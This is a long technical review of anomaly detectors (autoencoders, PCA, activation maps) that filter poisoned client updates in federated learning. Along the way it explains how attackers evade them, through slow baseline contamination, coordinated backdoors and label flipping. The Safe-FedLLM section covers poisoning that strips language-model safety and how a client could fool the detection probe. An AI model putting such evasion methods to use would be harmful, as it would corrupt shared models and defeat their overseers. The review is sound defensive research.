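Bellafqira and colleagues retested Fedcvae alongside their own detector on IID MNIST. They used 1,000 clients, made 10% or 30% of them malicious, and had the server pick 50 per round. Against additive noise and sign flipping, Fedcvae kept the shared model's accuracy close to that of a run without an attack. It failed when malicious clients set all their parameters to zero, and when they planted a backdoor by adding a white square of 10 × 10 pixels to pictures of the digit 8 and labelling them as 3. It did worse against the backdoor as the number of attackers increased.

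They attribute the failures to the surrogate vectors of parameters, which they say are a poor guide to attacks that change the parameters only slightly. This fits the backdoor well, because a client that trains normally on partly altered pictures can end up about as far from the median as an honest client, and the score depends mostly on that distance. It fits the other failure less well, because setting every weight in a network to zero is a drastic change. Still, zero is much closer to ordinary weights than the value of 100 in *FREPD*, so a detector that catches one same-value attack may miss another. The developers of a competing method ran the retest, and it covers a single easy dataset. But Fedcvae's two failures are hard to excuse there, since honest updates are most alike when clients are IID.

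## How is the detector trained without clean updates?

An autoencoder has to learn from honest updates before it can recognise unusual ones. But the server can't pick out honest updates unless it already has a working detector. If the server trains the autoencoder on everything it receives, the autoencoder learns to rebuild the poisoned updates too. This narrows the gap between honest and malicious reconstruction errors, as Huang (2025) points out in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto. PCA has the same weakness, because a strong attack can become one of its components.

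Published detectors make up for the missing clean updates with an assumption, and each assumption can fail in its own way.

| What the detector learns from | What the server assumes | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated honest training on public data | Public data resemble the clients' data | Honest clients with unusual data look malicious |
| Updates from earlier rounds | Those rounds were mostly clean | Slow poisoning becomes part of what is normal |
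| Updates from the current round | Most clients in the round are honest | A large or coordinated group goes unnoticed |
| The half of the updates that is easiest to rebuild | Malicious updates are harder to rebuild | Similar malicious updates stay in, and unusual honest ones drop out |
| Labelled updates from simulated attacks | Real attacks resemble the simulated ones | A new kind of attack gets through |
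| Each update on its own | Ordinary training could not produce a malicious update | Clients that train normally on poisoned data pass |

### Simulating honest clients

For their 2020 VAE detector, Li and colleagues assume that the server has a public dataset, which they argue developers need anyway to design the shared model. The server uses this dataset to train a model of the same kind as the shared one, saves the weights after every training step, and then trains the VAE on those weights. An attacker can't contaminate the VAE's training set because no client contributes to it.

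Real clients, however, do not train on the whole dataset. In the MNIST test, most clients held only two digits, while the central run used all ten. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this biases honest updates, but argue that the bias is small compared with the distance between malicious updates and central ones. They support this with two plots of the VAE's codes, one for additive noise on MNIST and one for sign flipping on FEMNIST.

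The plots give little evidence about subtler attacks. Suppose an honest client has unusual data that put its update at a distance of 1 from the central ones. The detector can easily separate it from a sign-flipping client at a distance of 20. But if a label-flipping client is at a distance of only 0.7, any threshold that flags the attacker also flags the honest client.

The public data also matched the clients' data unusually well. Li and colleagues used the test sets of the same three benchmarks that supplied the clients' data, so the server's digits came from the same collection as the clients' digits. A group of hospitals would be unlikely to find public scans that match its own patients and machines so closely. Researchers normally also use these test sets to measure the final model's accuracy, so the experiment did not keep the detector's training data separate from the evaluation data.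 This overlap is a smaller concern than the close match, since the detector only decides which clients to exclude and the overlap probably had little direct effect on accuracy.

A server could make the simulation more realistic by dividing the public data among artificial clients with different mixes of classes. The detector would then train on some of the variation among honest clients, but the mixes would be a guess at how the real clients differ. A simpler use of good public data is to compute a reference update from it, as FLTrust does.

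### Earlier updates and slow contamination

Updates stored from earlier rounds come from the real clients, so they reflect how those clients differ. *SpectralKrum* also keeps a buffer from earlier rounds, but it stores aggregates instead of individual updates. The server has to keep replacing old updates, because normal updates change as the model converges. This gives an attacker a way to change what the detector treats as normal.

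The best measurements of this effect come from network security. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector recorded the traffic on 54 links of the Abilene backbone network every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. It fitted PCA with four components to one week of data and flagged any moment in the next week with a large residual.

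The attacker in the study controls one point where traffic enters the network. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends widely varying amounts of junk traffic along the route it plans to attack. The junk adds variance along that route, so the subspace turns towards it, and the later flood leaves a smaller residual.

With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. An attacker that sent more junk traffic when the route was already busy doubled the miss rate by raising traffic on the route by an average of 4%, and increased the miss rate to 24% by raising traffic by an average of 10%. Switching the junk traffic on and off at random was less effective. Using more principal components did not help the detector, perhaps because the extra components can also capture variation caused by the junk traffic.

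Rubinstein and colleagues also tested an attack that grows slowly while the operator keeps refitting the detector. Increasing the traffic by 5% each week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

Deleting flagged data before refitting does not necessarily stop such an attack. Suppose a server describes each update by one number. Honest values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The server accepts values within three standard deviations of zero, then recalculates the standard deviation from what it accepted. A share $\varepsilon$ of the updates is malicious, and the attacker places them just inside the limit, half on each side. If the server's current estimate is $\sigma$, the next one is

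$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\varepsilon)\,s^2 + 9\varepsilon\,\sigma^2$$

The estimate settles about 31% above the honest value when 5% of updates are malicious, and at three times the honest value when 10% are. If more than one in nine are malicious, it never settles. With 20% malicious updates and $s = 1$, the limit grows from 3 to 4.8, 7.0 and 9.8 in three refits. After the third refit, the server accepts a malicious value of 9 that it would have rejected at the start, even though every value it used for refitting had passed the check at the time.

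The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median, can limit this growth because extreme values hardly affect it. If the server in the example uses it to estimate the standard deviation, 20% malicious updates raise the limit from 3 to about 3.9, and the limit stays there however often the server refits.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applies this principle by replacing ordinary PCA with a robust version that finds the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. Under heavy poisoning, the ordinary detector performed close to random guessing, while the robust one kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

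The same principle applies to model updates, but the benefit may be smaller. The network detector had 2,016 measurements per week for each of 54 links. A federated server may have 50 updates per round, each with thousands or millions of parameters, which makes robust directions much harder to estimate. A median also protects the server only while fewer than half of the updates are malicious.

### Fitting on the current round

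A server can avoid slow contamination by fitting a new detector to each round's updates and discarding it afterwards. This requires neither public data nor a clean history, but most clients in every round have to be honest.

Training on a single round's updates suits PCA with a few components better than an autoencoder. With only 50 updates to train on, an autoencoder with hundreds of thousands of parameters could memorise them all, including the malicious ones, and every client would then get a low reconstruction error.

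Attacks also differ in how easily a detector learns them by accident. If malicious clients add independent noise, their updates share no pattern that fits into a short code, so their reconstruction errors stay high even when the detector trains on them. Sign-flipped updates share a pattern because each is roughly the opposite of an honest one. A VAE with a 100-number code can use one number to record whether the signs are reversed, and so reconstruct both honest and flipped updates.

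### Filtering and refitting

Huang tries to clean the training set with a first detector and then trains a second one on what is left. The method has three stages:

1. Collect updates from early rounds, train an ordinary VAE on all of them, and keep the 50% with the lowest reconstruction errors.
2. Train a second VAE on this half, limiting each number in the code to the range from −2.5 to 2.5.
3. In later rounds, score each new update with the second VAE. Exclude clients whose error is more than two standard deviations above the average error of the half kept in the first stage, and average the rest.

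The limit in the second stage comes from a truncated Gaussian prior. The standard normal prior in an ordinary VAE penalizes large code numbers but still allows them, while the truncated version excludes numbers beyond 2.5. The encoder's codes must stay within the same range, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the encoder can produce a code that the prior excludes.

Limiting the size of the code can help detect oversized updates. Suppose a model's two parameters normally change by equal amounts, and the decoder outputs the code number twice. Without a limit, the autoencoder rebuilds (30, 30) perfectly from the code 30. With the limit, the closest it can get is (2.5, 2.5), so the error is very large. The limit matters less for updates of ordinary size, because about 99% of a standard normal distribution lies within it.

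Filtering helps if malicious updates are harder for the first VAE to rebuild than honest ones. Suppose 30 of 100 updates are malicious, and the server discards the half with the highest errors. If that half includes 24 of the malicious updates, only six remain, and the malicious share of the training set falls from 30% to 12%. If the errors don't depend on whether a client is malicious, the share stays at about 30%. If the attackers send nearly identical updates that are easier to rebuild than the varied honest ones, the server may keep all 30. The share then rises to 60%, and the second VAE trains mainly on the attackers' updates. The first stage also tends to discard updates from honest clients with rare data, so the second VAE has few examples from which to learn that these updates are normal.

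Huang tested the method on MNIST with 100 clients, most of which held images of only two digits. The malicious clients either reversed the signs of their parameters or added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives results, in percent, for the two-stage method and for a single VAE trained on all updates.

| Attack and share of malicious clients | Precision, single VAE | Precision, two-stage | Recall, single VAE | Recall, two-stage |
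|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping, 10% | 84.5 | 94.3 | 80.4 | 89.9 |
| Sign flipping, 20% | 85.0 | 92.2 | 77.1 | 90.3 |
| Sign flipping, 30% | 92.3 | 91.9 | 78.2 | 90.6 |
| Noise, 10% | 89.9 | 99.1 | 82.6 | 95.3 |
| Noise, 20% | 87.2 | 99.5 | 84.2 | 95.1 |
| Noise, 30% | 85.6 | 99.6 | 80.0 | 96.6 |

The two-stage method found more attackers than the single VAE in every test. It did better against noise than against sign flipping, which is consistent with a contaminated VAE learning the pattern of reversed signs. When 30% of clients flipped signs, the shared model reached about 90% accuracy with the defence and about 50% without it. With 30% noisy clients, accuracy stayed above 88% with the two-stage method and levelled off around 80% with the single VAE.

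These results don't show how much of the gain came from refitting, because the two methods also differ in their code limits and thresholds, and Huang did not test these changes separately. Some of the reported scores are inconsistent. For the single VAE with 10% noisy clients, precision and recall are both above 0.82, so their harmonic mean, the F1 score, should be too, but it is reported as 0.764. The improvement in recall is large enough to take seriously, but only for two crude attacks on an easy dataset. Huang did not test coordinated attackers, who could turn the filter against honest clients.

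### Learning from labelled attacks

A server that can simulate honest clients can also simulate malicious ones. This gives it updates labeled as honest or poisoned, so it can train a classifier to tell them apart instead of looking for anything unusual. Wan and Chen (2021) took this approach in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*. Like Li and colleagues, they gave the server the benchmarks' test data, which it used to run small federated training jobs with simulated attackers.

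In a real round, the server first takes the median of each parameter as a guess at the honest average. It shortens the updates by applying PCA to each layer, and two small neural networks encode the guess and the clients' updates. The cosine similarity $s_i$ between the encoded guess and the encoded update of client $i$ determines the client's weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c s_i}}{\sum_j e^{c s_j}}$$

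With $n$ clients, the server sets any weight below $0.5/n$ to zero. It then repeats the calculation with the weighted average as its new guess. Before deployment, it trains the two networks to bring the final average as close as possible to the average of the honest updates.

Wan and Chen used $c = 10$. Suppose eight of ten clients have a similarity of 0.9 and the other two have 0.5. The difference of 0.4 makes each of those two clients' weights $e^4$, or about 55, times smaller than each of the others'. Each gets about 0.2% of the total weight, below the 5% cut-off, so the server ignores both.

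The defence may fail against an attack that the server did not simulate. Wan and Chen tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and two attacks, a backdoor and a reversal of the whole update. The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor succeeded, for each set of attacks the defence had learned from.

| Attacks used in training | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
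|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no defence | 57.4 | 81.9 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| Backdoor | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 13.0 |
| Reversed updates | 8.7 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 34.2 |
| Both | 7.6 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 38.0 |

A defence trained only on reversed updates stopped most of the backdoor's effect with up to three attackers. Wan and Chen explain that reversing an update changes every parameter, so the networks learn to attend to all of them, including those that a backdoor changes. With four attackers, the backdoor succeeded more than twice as often as one the defence had been trained on.

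Simulating more attacks did not reliably help. The defence trained on both attacks did worst of the three against four backdoor attackers and against four clients that reversed their updates. Its accuracy against the reversed updates was 44.7%, compared with 66.6% for the defence trained on reversal alone. Wan and Chen suggest that the model becomes more conservative when it has to avoid false alarms across several kinds of attack.

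The defence can fail when a known attack changes slightly. When attackers moved the backdoor's trigger to another part of the image, the defence still worked against one or two of them but not against three or four. A single unfamiliar update stands out from the rest, but if several clients share the same unfamiliar feature, the model can't distinguish an attack from ordinary photographs with an object in that part of the image.

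### A probe for language-model updates

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies labelled training to large language models. Clients adapt the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $BA$. The clients train only $A$ and $B$, so their updates are far smaller than the full model.

The detector, which Tao and colleagues call a probe, is a logistic regression. It takes the change in the $B$ matrices of the model's first layer, rescaled to length one, and outputs the probability that the update is malicious. The server trains the probe before federated training starts, using labelled updates from a simulation in which half the clients are malicious.

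The malicious clients in these experiments fine-tune the model on harmful conversations but otherwise train normally. When 30% of clients were malicious, the share of harmful prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B passed a simple safety test fell from 90.8% to 51.7%. Three versions of the defence raised it to between 84.4% and 91.9%, while DnC, which filters updates by their projections, raised it to only 60.0%. These figures are for one of four combinations of harmless and harmful data. On the same data with Qwen2.5 7B, DnC reached 80.6% and beat two of the three versions, which scored about 70%.

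One version uses the probe to check every local training step, and another checks only the final update. Across all the tests with Llama, these two found at least 97% of malicious updates but flagged between 2.5% and 18.3% of honest ones. In the third version, the probe checks a separate copy of the LoRA matrices, which each client trains only for detection. This version found at least 99% of malicious updates and flagged at most 0.6% of honest ones. But a malicious client that controls its own software could train this copy on harmless conversations and still send a poisoned update for the shared model.

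The first two versions also become less precise as training continues, because the shared model grows less like the one the probe was trained on. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after round 20 of 100. An attacker who behaves honestly until then would keep a high weight for the remaining 80 rounds.

The probe also depends on the details of the simulation. LoRA usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for $B$ is proportional to $GA^\top$, so the same conversations change $B$ differently when $A$ starts from different values. Tao and colleagues list the need for identical starting values as a limitation, and they warn that a probe trained for one language model may not work for another.

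They took more care than Li and colleagues to keep the data separate, by removing the clients' training samples from the probe's data. But both sets came from the same collections of harmless and harmful conversations, so the high detection rates don't show whether the probe would detect other kinds of harmful text.

### Checking whether training could produce the update

*FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) avoids the need for clean updates by checking, separately for each update, whether ordinary training on some small dataset could have produced it. Its reconstruction error is high when the server can't reproduce an update by training the shared model, however common such updates are, whereas an autoencoder's error is high when an update is unlike those it was trained on.

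For each client, the server starts with ten artificial examples made of random noise. It trains a copy of the current shared model on them for five steps and compares the resulting change $u$ with the client's update $g$:

$$e = \frac{\lVert u - g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The server then adjusts the examples, their labels and the learning rate to reduce this error, and repeats the process until the error falls below 0.6 or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. It keeps each client's examples for the next round, which saves time because an honest client's data change little.

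An error of 1 is no better than the server would get by leaving the model unchanged. If $u$ has the length that fits $g$ best, the error is the squared sine of the angle between them, so an error of 0.3 means an angle of 33° and an error of 0.7 means 57°. Xie and colleagues report errors between 0 and 0.3 for honest clients and between 0.7 and 1.0 for clients that manipulate their updates directly.

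The last-layer gradient may explain why the two ranges are so far apart. In a genuine gradient, the values at each output node are combinations of the feature vectors of real examples, and the same examples determine the changes in the earlier layers. An attacker who perturbs each parameter breaks these connections, so no small dataset can reproduce the perturbed gradient.

Xie and colleagues tested seven model poisoning attacks on three image datasets, with 28 malicious clients out of 100 and strongly non-IID data (α = 0.1). In every test, the method identified all the malicious clients the first time they took part and excluded no honest ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 61% under every attack, while the worst attack reduced accuracy with plain averaging to 11.8%. Detection remained perfect with 72 malicious clients out of 100, although methods that rely on an honest majority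 could not be expected to work there. It also remained perfect at α = 0.05, where honest clients differ even more. The server has to run a separate optimisation for every client in every round.

The method can't detect clients that train normally on poisoned data, because their updates do come from real training. Two of the seven attacks were backdoors, but those attackers also enlarged their updates. By the same reasoning, a backdoor client that doesn't enlarge its update should go undetected.

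Label flipping gets past the detector for the same reason. When malicious clients in Xie and colleagues' experiments shifted every label to the next class, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 53.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.0% to 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST. They consider this loss acceptable compared with the damage from model poisoning, and suggest combining the method with a rule that limits the size of updates. The combination raised accuracy to 83.3% on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 54.3% on CIFAR-10.

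## Does it help to reconstruct activations instead of weights?

A surrogate vector can leave out the weights that an attacker changes. But the server has each client's whole model, so it can also run the model on inputs it chooses and examine the activations, which are the numbers that each unit of the network computes for a particular input. An activation map is the collection of activations for one or more layers.

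Suppose a unit's two inputs are 10 and 0.1 for a typical image. Raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the unit's activation by 1, while raising the second weight by 0.1 raises it by only 0.01. A detector that measures distances between weights treats the two changes as equal, although the first changes the activation a hundred times as much.

More generally, a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters changes the activations for an input $x$ by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. The total squared change over the server's inputs is then

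$$\sum_x \lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2$$

This is a weighted version of the squared length of $\Delta$. Parameter changes that strongly affect the activations on the server's inputs get a large weight, and those that don't affect them get zero weight. Activations therefore help only if the attack changes how the model processes the inputs the server uses. Backdoors are difficult to detect this way because the server doesn't know the trigger, so it can notice a backdoor only through side effects on other inputs.

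Four detectors reconstruct activations instead of weights. Bellafqira and colleagues proposed FedCAM and tested it against Fedcvae. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) adapts FedCAM to non-IID data. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses random noise instead of real images. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LayerCAM-AE, which turns the activations into heat maps.

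| Method | Inputs for each client's model | Attacks tested | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedCAM | 100 labelled images | Noise, sign flipping, zero weights, backdoor | 10%, 30% |
| FL-CLEANER | 250 labelled images, or 500 against backdoors | Noise, sign flipping, constant weights, enlarged updates, two backdoors | 30% |
| FedNIA | 100 random noise inputs | Corrupted images, label flipping, backdoor | 2% to 20% |
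| LayerCAM-AE | One image | Untargeted model poisoning within a distance limit | 12.5%, and 50% in one test |

The server has to run every client's model on every input in every round, so the amount of computation per client depends largely on the number of inputs. Clients do no extra work. Like the detectors that use weights, all four methods are incompatible with secure aggregation.

### FedCAM

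Before federated training starts, the server trains a copy of the model on its 100 images and saves it after every epoch. It then runs the images through each saved copy and records the activations of the 128-unit second-to-last layer. It subtracts the geometric median of these activations over the epochs and trains a conditional VAE on the differences, with the image's label as the condition so that the VAE can learn separate patterns for a 3 and an 8.

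In each round, the server runs the same images through the clients' models and subtracts the geometric median over the clients:

$$\hat{F}_u = F_u - \text{GeoMed}(F_1, \dots, F_U)$$

Here $F_u$ is the activation map of client $u$, and $U$ is the number of clients in the round. The VAE reconstructs $F_u$ as $\hat{F}_u$, and the server excludes clients whose average reconstruction error over the images is above the round's mean.

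The VAE learns how one model's activations differ between epochs, but the server uses it to judge how different clients' activations differ within a round. This assumes that the two kinds of difference look alike, which isn't guaranteed. The assumption is at least plausible on IID data, because honest clients then differ from each other mainly by chance.

FedCAM did about as well as Fedcvae against noise and sign flipping. It also kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked run against zero weights and the white-square backdoor, where Fedcvae failed, and the backdoor stopped working almost as soon as training began. Zero weights are easy to detect from activations because a model whose parameters are all zero has zero activations for every image. FedCAM's success against the backdoor is more surprising because the server's images don't contain the square. But the square covers 100 of the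 image's 784 pixels, so ordinary digits may overlap with it and activate some of the same units. A backdoor that used a small mark in a corner that digits never reach would probably change the activations for ordinary images less.

FedCAM would also miss an attack that changes only the output layer, because the activations it checks, those of the second-to-last layer, don't depend on the output layer's weights. Label flipping is easiest to see in those weights. A malicious client that flips labels and trains only the output layer would return a model with exactly the same second-to-last-layer activations as the model it received. Bellafqira and colleagues did not test label flipping.

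Unlike Fedcvae, FedCAM also trains its VAE beforehand and relies on labelled images, so comparing the two does not show that activations made the difference. Bellafqira and colleagues credit FedCAM's success against backdoors mostly to the VAE and its condition. If they are right, a VAE trained beforehand might also have improved the results for weights.

### FL-CLEANER

Ben Ghali and colleagues report that FedCAM fails on non-IID data. Honest clients with unusual data get reconstruction errors about as high as the attackers', and the mean threshold removes around half of the clients in each round. Removing so many clients matters more when the remaining ones can't make up for the missing data.

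FL-CLEANER changes how the server trains the VAE. The server skips the first ten epochs of its own training run, when activations are still erratic, and uses activations from the next ten. It also records every layer, including the output layer, which FedCAM does not cover. After subtracting the geometric median, it applies a sigmoid function to map every value to between 0 and 1.

The reconstruction errors are then so small that training can reduce the loss most easily by bringing the Kullback–Leibler divergence to zero. The code would then carry no information about the input, a failure known as posterior collapse. To avoid this, the server multiplies the divergence by a weight $\beta$:

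$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The weight is zero at first, so the VAE learns to reconstruct activations before the divergence begins to limit its codes.

FL-CLEANER also replaces the mean threshold with a search for a gap. The server sorts the clients by error and accepts them in order, starting with the lowest, until the gap to the next error is more than 30% of the round's range of errors. If the errors are 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 4.0 and 4.1, the range is 3.1 and the largest allowed gap is 0.93, so the server stops after 1.5. One attacker with a very large error could stretch the range enough to let subtler attackers through.

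The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, half of whom took part in each round. In one non-IID split, each client's mix of classes came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. In the other, each client had only two classes, and some clients had far more images than others. FL-CLEANER found every client that flipped signs, added noise, sent constant weights or enlarged its update tenfold. It excluded no honest clients during these attacks and fewer than 1% when there was no attack.

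These are excellent results for such uneven data, but the attacks change the whole model. The backdoor tests, which used only the Dirichlet split, are harder to interpret. In the distributed attack, each malicious client trains on one quarter of the trigger. In Neurotoxin, malicious clients change only parameters that honest training is unlikely to overwrite. FLAME and FLDetector are earlier defences that filter clients by their updates. The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor succeeded, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

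| Attack and data | No defence | FLAME | FLDetector | FL-CLEANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, MNIST | 95.4 (21.2) | 0.0 (9.8) | 11.9 (85.7) | 0.2 (95.0) |
| Neurotoxin, MNIST | 9.1 (92.8) | 0.0 (16.8) | 9.6 (93.9) | 0.0 (95.1) |
| Distributed, Fashion-MNIST | 6.1 (65.8) | 9.1 (42.1) | 16.3 (75.0) | 0.2 (67.2) |
| Neurotoxin, Fashion-MNIST | 100 (59.6) | 23.4 (54.1) | 43.9 (71.4) | 0.3 (69.1) |

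Only two of the four attacks worked without a defence, and FL-CLEANER stopped both. But the distributed attack on MNIST also reduced ordinary accuracy to 21.2%, so the backdoor was not well hidden, and FL-CLEANER may have detected the general damage rather than the backdoor itself. FLAME's accuracy of 9.8% on MNIST is no better than guessing among ten digits, so it is a poor baseline.

The comparison with Fedcvae is also unclear, because Ben Ghali and colleagues describe Fedcvae as using an untrained VAE but then report that they trained it on all 10,000 test images. The comparison with FedCAM is more informative. FedCAM and FL-CLEANER both reconstruct activations, but only FL-CLEANER works on non-IID data, so how the server trains the VAE and sets the threshold must matter a great deal. As in the tests by Li and colleagues, the server's images came from the same benchmark as the clients'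 data.

### FedNIA

Hallaji and colleagues use noise, so they don't need matching images. In each round, the server generates 100 Gaussian noise inputs, runs them through every client's model and averages each unit's activation over the inputs. It does the same for the current shared model and trains an autoencoder on that model's averages. The server then excludes clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the round's mean.

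The autoencoder has a separate part for each layer, and its training loss gives every layer equal weight:

$$J = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{\frac{\lVert \alpha_l - \hat{\alpha}_l\rVert^2}{|\alpha_l|}}$$

Here $\alpha_l$ contains the activations of layer $l$, $|\alpha_l|$ is their number, and $L$ is the number of layers. Suppose each of 256 hidden units has an error of 0.1 and each of 10 output units has an error of 0.5. In a plain sum of squares, the two layers contribute almost equally, 2.56 and 2.5, although the output errors are five times as large. In FedNIA's loss, they contribute 0.1 and 0.5 before division by $L$.

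However, the server uses this formula only to train the autoencoder. In the published algorithm, each client's score is an ordinary distance over all the activations together, so wide layers can still dominate the decision.

It is also unclear how much the autoencoder learns. The algorithm averages the shared model's activations before training the autoencoder, which leaves one training vector per round. However, the reported batch size of ten suggests that the program used more. An autoencoder trained on one vector can learn to output that vector for any input. The score would then be the distance between the client's average activations and the shared model's, which the server could compute without an autoencoder. In either case, the training data contain no examples of how honest clients differ from the shared model.

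Even so, random noise can reveal label flipping. A client that relabels dogs as cats moves the dog output node's weights away from the average feature vector for dogs, $\bar{h}$. For a noise input with features $h$, this lowers the dog score by an amount proportional to $\bar{h} \cdot h$. ReLU features are never negative, so their dot product isn't either, and the dog score tends to fall even though the input looks nothing like a dog.

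An honest client with many pictures of cats and none of dogs has a similar effect, because its training raises the cat score and lowers the dog score for most inputs, including noise. Real pictures of dogs should separate the two cases better, because the flipped labels train the model to classify those pictures as cats. The server loses some of this information when it uses noise, but it doesn't need any data.

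Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA with 50 clients on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, using non-IID splits with α = 0.5. All the attackers trained normally on poisoned data, which makes the tests especially relevant to label flipping, an attack that most experiments with autoencoders have left out. FedNIA ranked first for every type of attack and dataset, but its lead was not statistically significant over the geometric median against backdoors or over FLAME against label flipping. The other defences included robust aggregation rules and methods that add noise or limit the size of updates. None was an autoencoder trained on weights, so the results can't show whether reconstructing activations works better than reconstructing weights.

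The server also has to train the autoencoder for 50 epochs in every round. Hallaji and colleagues found that running time grows in proportion to the number of clients. In a run without attackers, the shared model at first learned more slowly than under plain averaging, which they attribute to the autoencoder still training.

### LayerCAM-AE

LayerCAM is a technique for showing which parts of an image influence a classifier's output. Zheng and colleagues apply it to each client's model using the same test image. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ after the last convolutional layer, and let $Y_c$ be the score for class $c$ before the softmax function. The value of the heat map at that position is

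$$M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose two channels have activations 2 and 3 and derivatives 0.5 and −1. The inner ReLU replaces the negative derivative with zero, so the value is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 1. The derivatives depend on the output layer's weights, so changing those weights can alter the map.

In each round, the server trains an autoencoder on all the clients' heat maps, including the malicious ones. It provisionally flags clients whose reconstruction error exceeds the mean by a set multiple of the standard deviation. Every third round, it is supposed to exclude clients flagged in at least two of the last three rounds, but the printed formula keeps the clients with the most flags. This is presumably a misprint, since the reported results would otherwise make no sense.

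The experiments had 21 honest clients and three attackers. The attackers could see the honest models and looked for the most damaging model within a set Euclidean distance of the shared model. The data were CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The shared model was a large image classifier, either ResNet-50 or RegNetY-800MF.

Zheng and colleagues included a useful intermediate method that keeps the heat maps but replaces the autoencoder with Krum's distance rule. The table gives the percentage of malicious clients that each method found. The non-IID splits used α = 0.5.

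| Model and data | Multi-Krum, weights | Krum, heat maps | Autoencoder, heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SVHN, IID | 8.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN, non-IID | 7.0 | 51.7 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, IID | 8.0 | 63.7 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 7.7 | 33.7 | 100 |
| RegNetY, SVHN, IID | 6.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| RegNetY, SVHN, non-IID | 7.3 | 54.7 | 100 |
| RegNetY, CIFAR-100, IID | 9.3 | 80.7 | 100 |
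| RegNetY, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 10.0 | 95.0 | 100 |

The first two columns of results come closest to isolating the effect of using activations. The decision rule is nearly the same in both, and the reported false positive rates imply that each method flagged three clients per round. Picking three of the 24 clients at random would find 12.5% of the attackers on average. Multi-Krum on weights did worse, so the malicious models were apparently closer to their neighbours than many honest ones. Krum on heat maps did much better in all eight settings.

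However, the setting favours heat maps. The attackers had to stay close to the shared model in Euclidean distance, which makes them hard to detect from distances between weights, and they did not try to keep their heat maps normal. The result might reverse for attackers who kept their heat maps normal but did not stay close to the shared model.

The autoencoder found every attacker and flagged no honest clients, but the reason for its advantage over Krum is unclear. In a test with more uneven data (α = 0.1), honest clients had average errors of about 0.007 and all three attackers had errors of 0.214, so the attackers' maps were probably very similar to each other. An autoencoder with 128 hidden units should be able to learn one more pattern that appears in three of its 24 training maps, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. Perhaps 200 epochs were enough to fit the honest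 majority but not the attackers.

Detection also depends on the type of heat map. The older GradCAM technique produced blank maps for four of the 21 honest clients in one round, and the autoencoder wrongly flagged all four clients. When the number of attackers rose from three to 12 of the 24 clients, LayerCAM-AE's accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-100 fell by at most 8.1 points, while the accuracy of Krum on heat maps fell by up to 50 points.

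On a high-end consumer graphics card, making the heat maps took 0.83 seconds per round and training the autoencoder took 12.4 seconds, a total of about 0.55 seconds per client. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* that the autoencoder's computation grows in proportion to the number of maps.

They also argue that a malicious model that significantly lowers accuracy must change the heat map noticeably. This argument doesn't cover label flipping or backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, and the 2024 experiments include neither. The test also uses only one image, so if the server happens to pick a butterfly, a client that relabels dogs as cats may hardly change the map.

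Neither the FedCAM experiments nor the later ones directly test whether reconstructing activations works better than reconstructing weights. A direct test would train the same autoencoder once on sampled weights and once on activations from the same clients, use the same threshold, and include ordinary label flipping among the attacks.

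## Where is the threshold set, and how many honest clients does it reject?

Whether a detector reconstructs weights or activations, it gives the server one error per client, and the server uses a threshold to decide which errors are too high. Most of the autoencoder detectors described so far calculate this threshold from the current round's errors, including those of malicious clients. The number of honest clients rejected therefore depends on how many attackers are present.

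### The mean as a threshold

Li and colleagues remove every client whose error is above the round's mean, and newer defences still use this rule. In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025), the server makes a rough list of reliable clients based on how far each model has moved, trains an autoencoder on those clients' models, and excludes every client with an above-average error.

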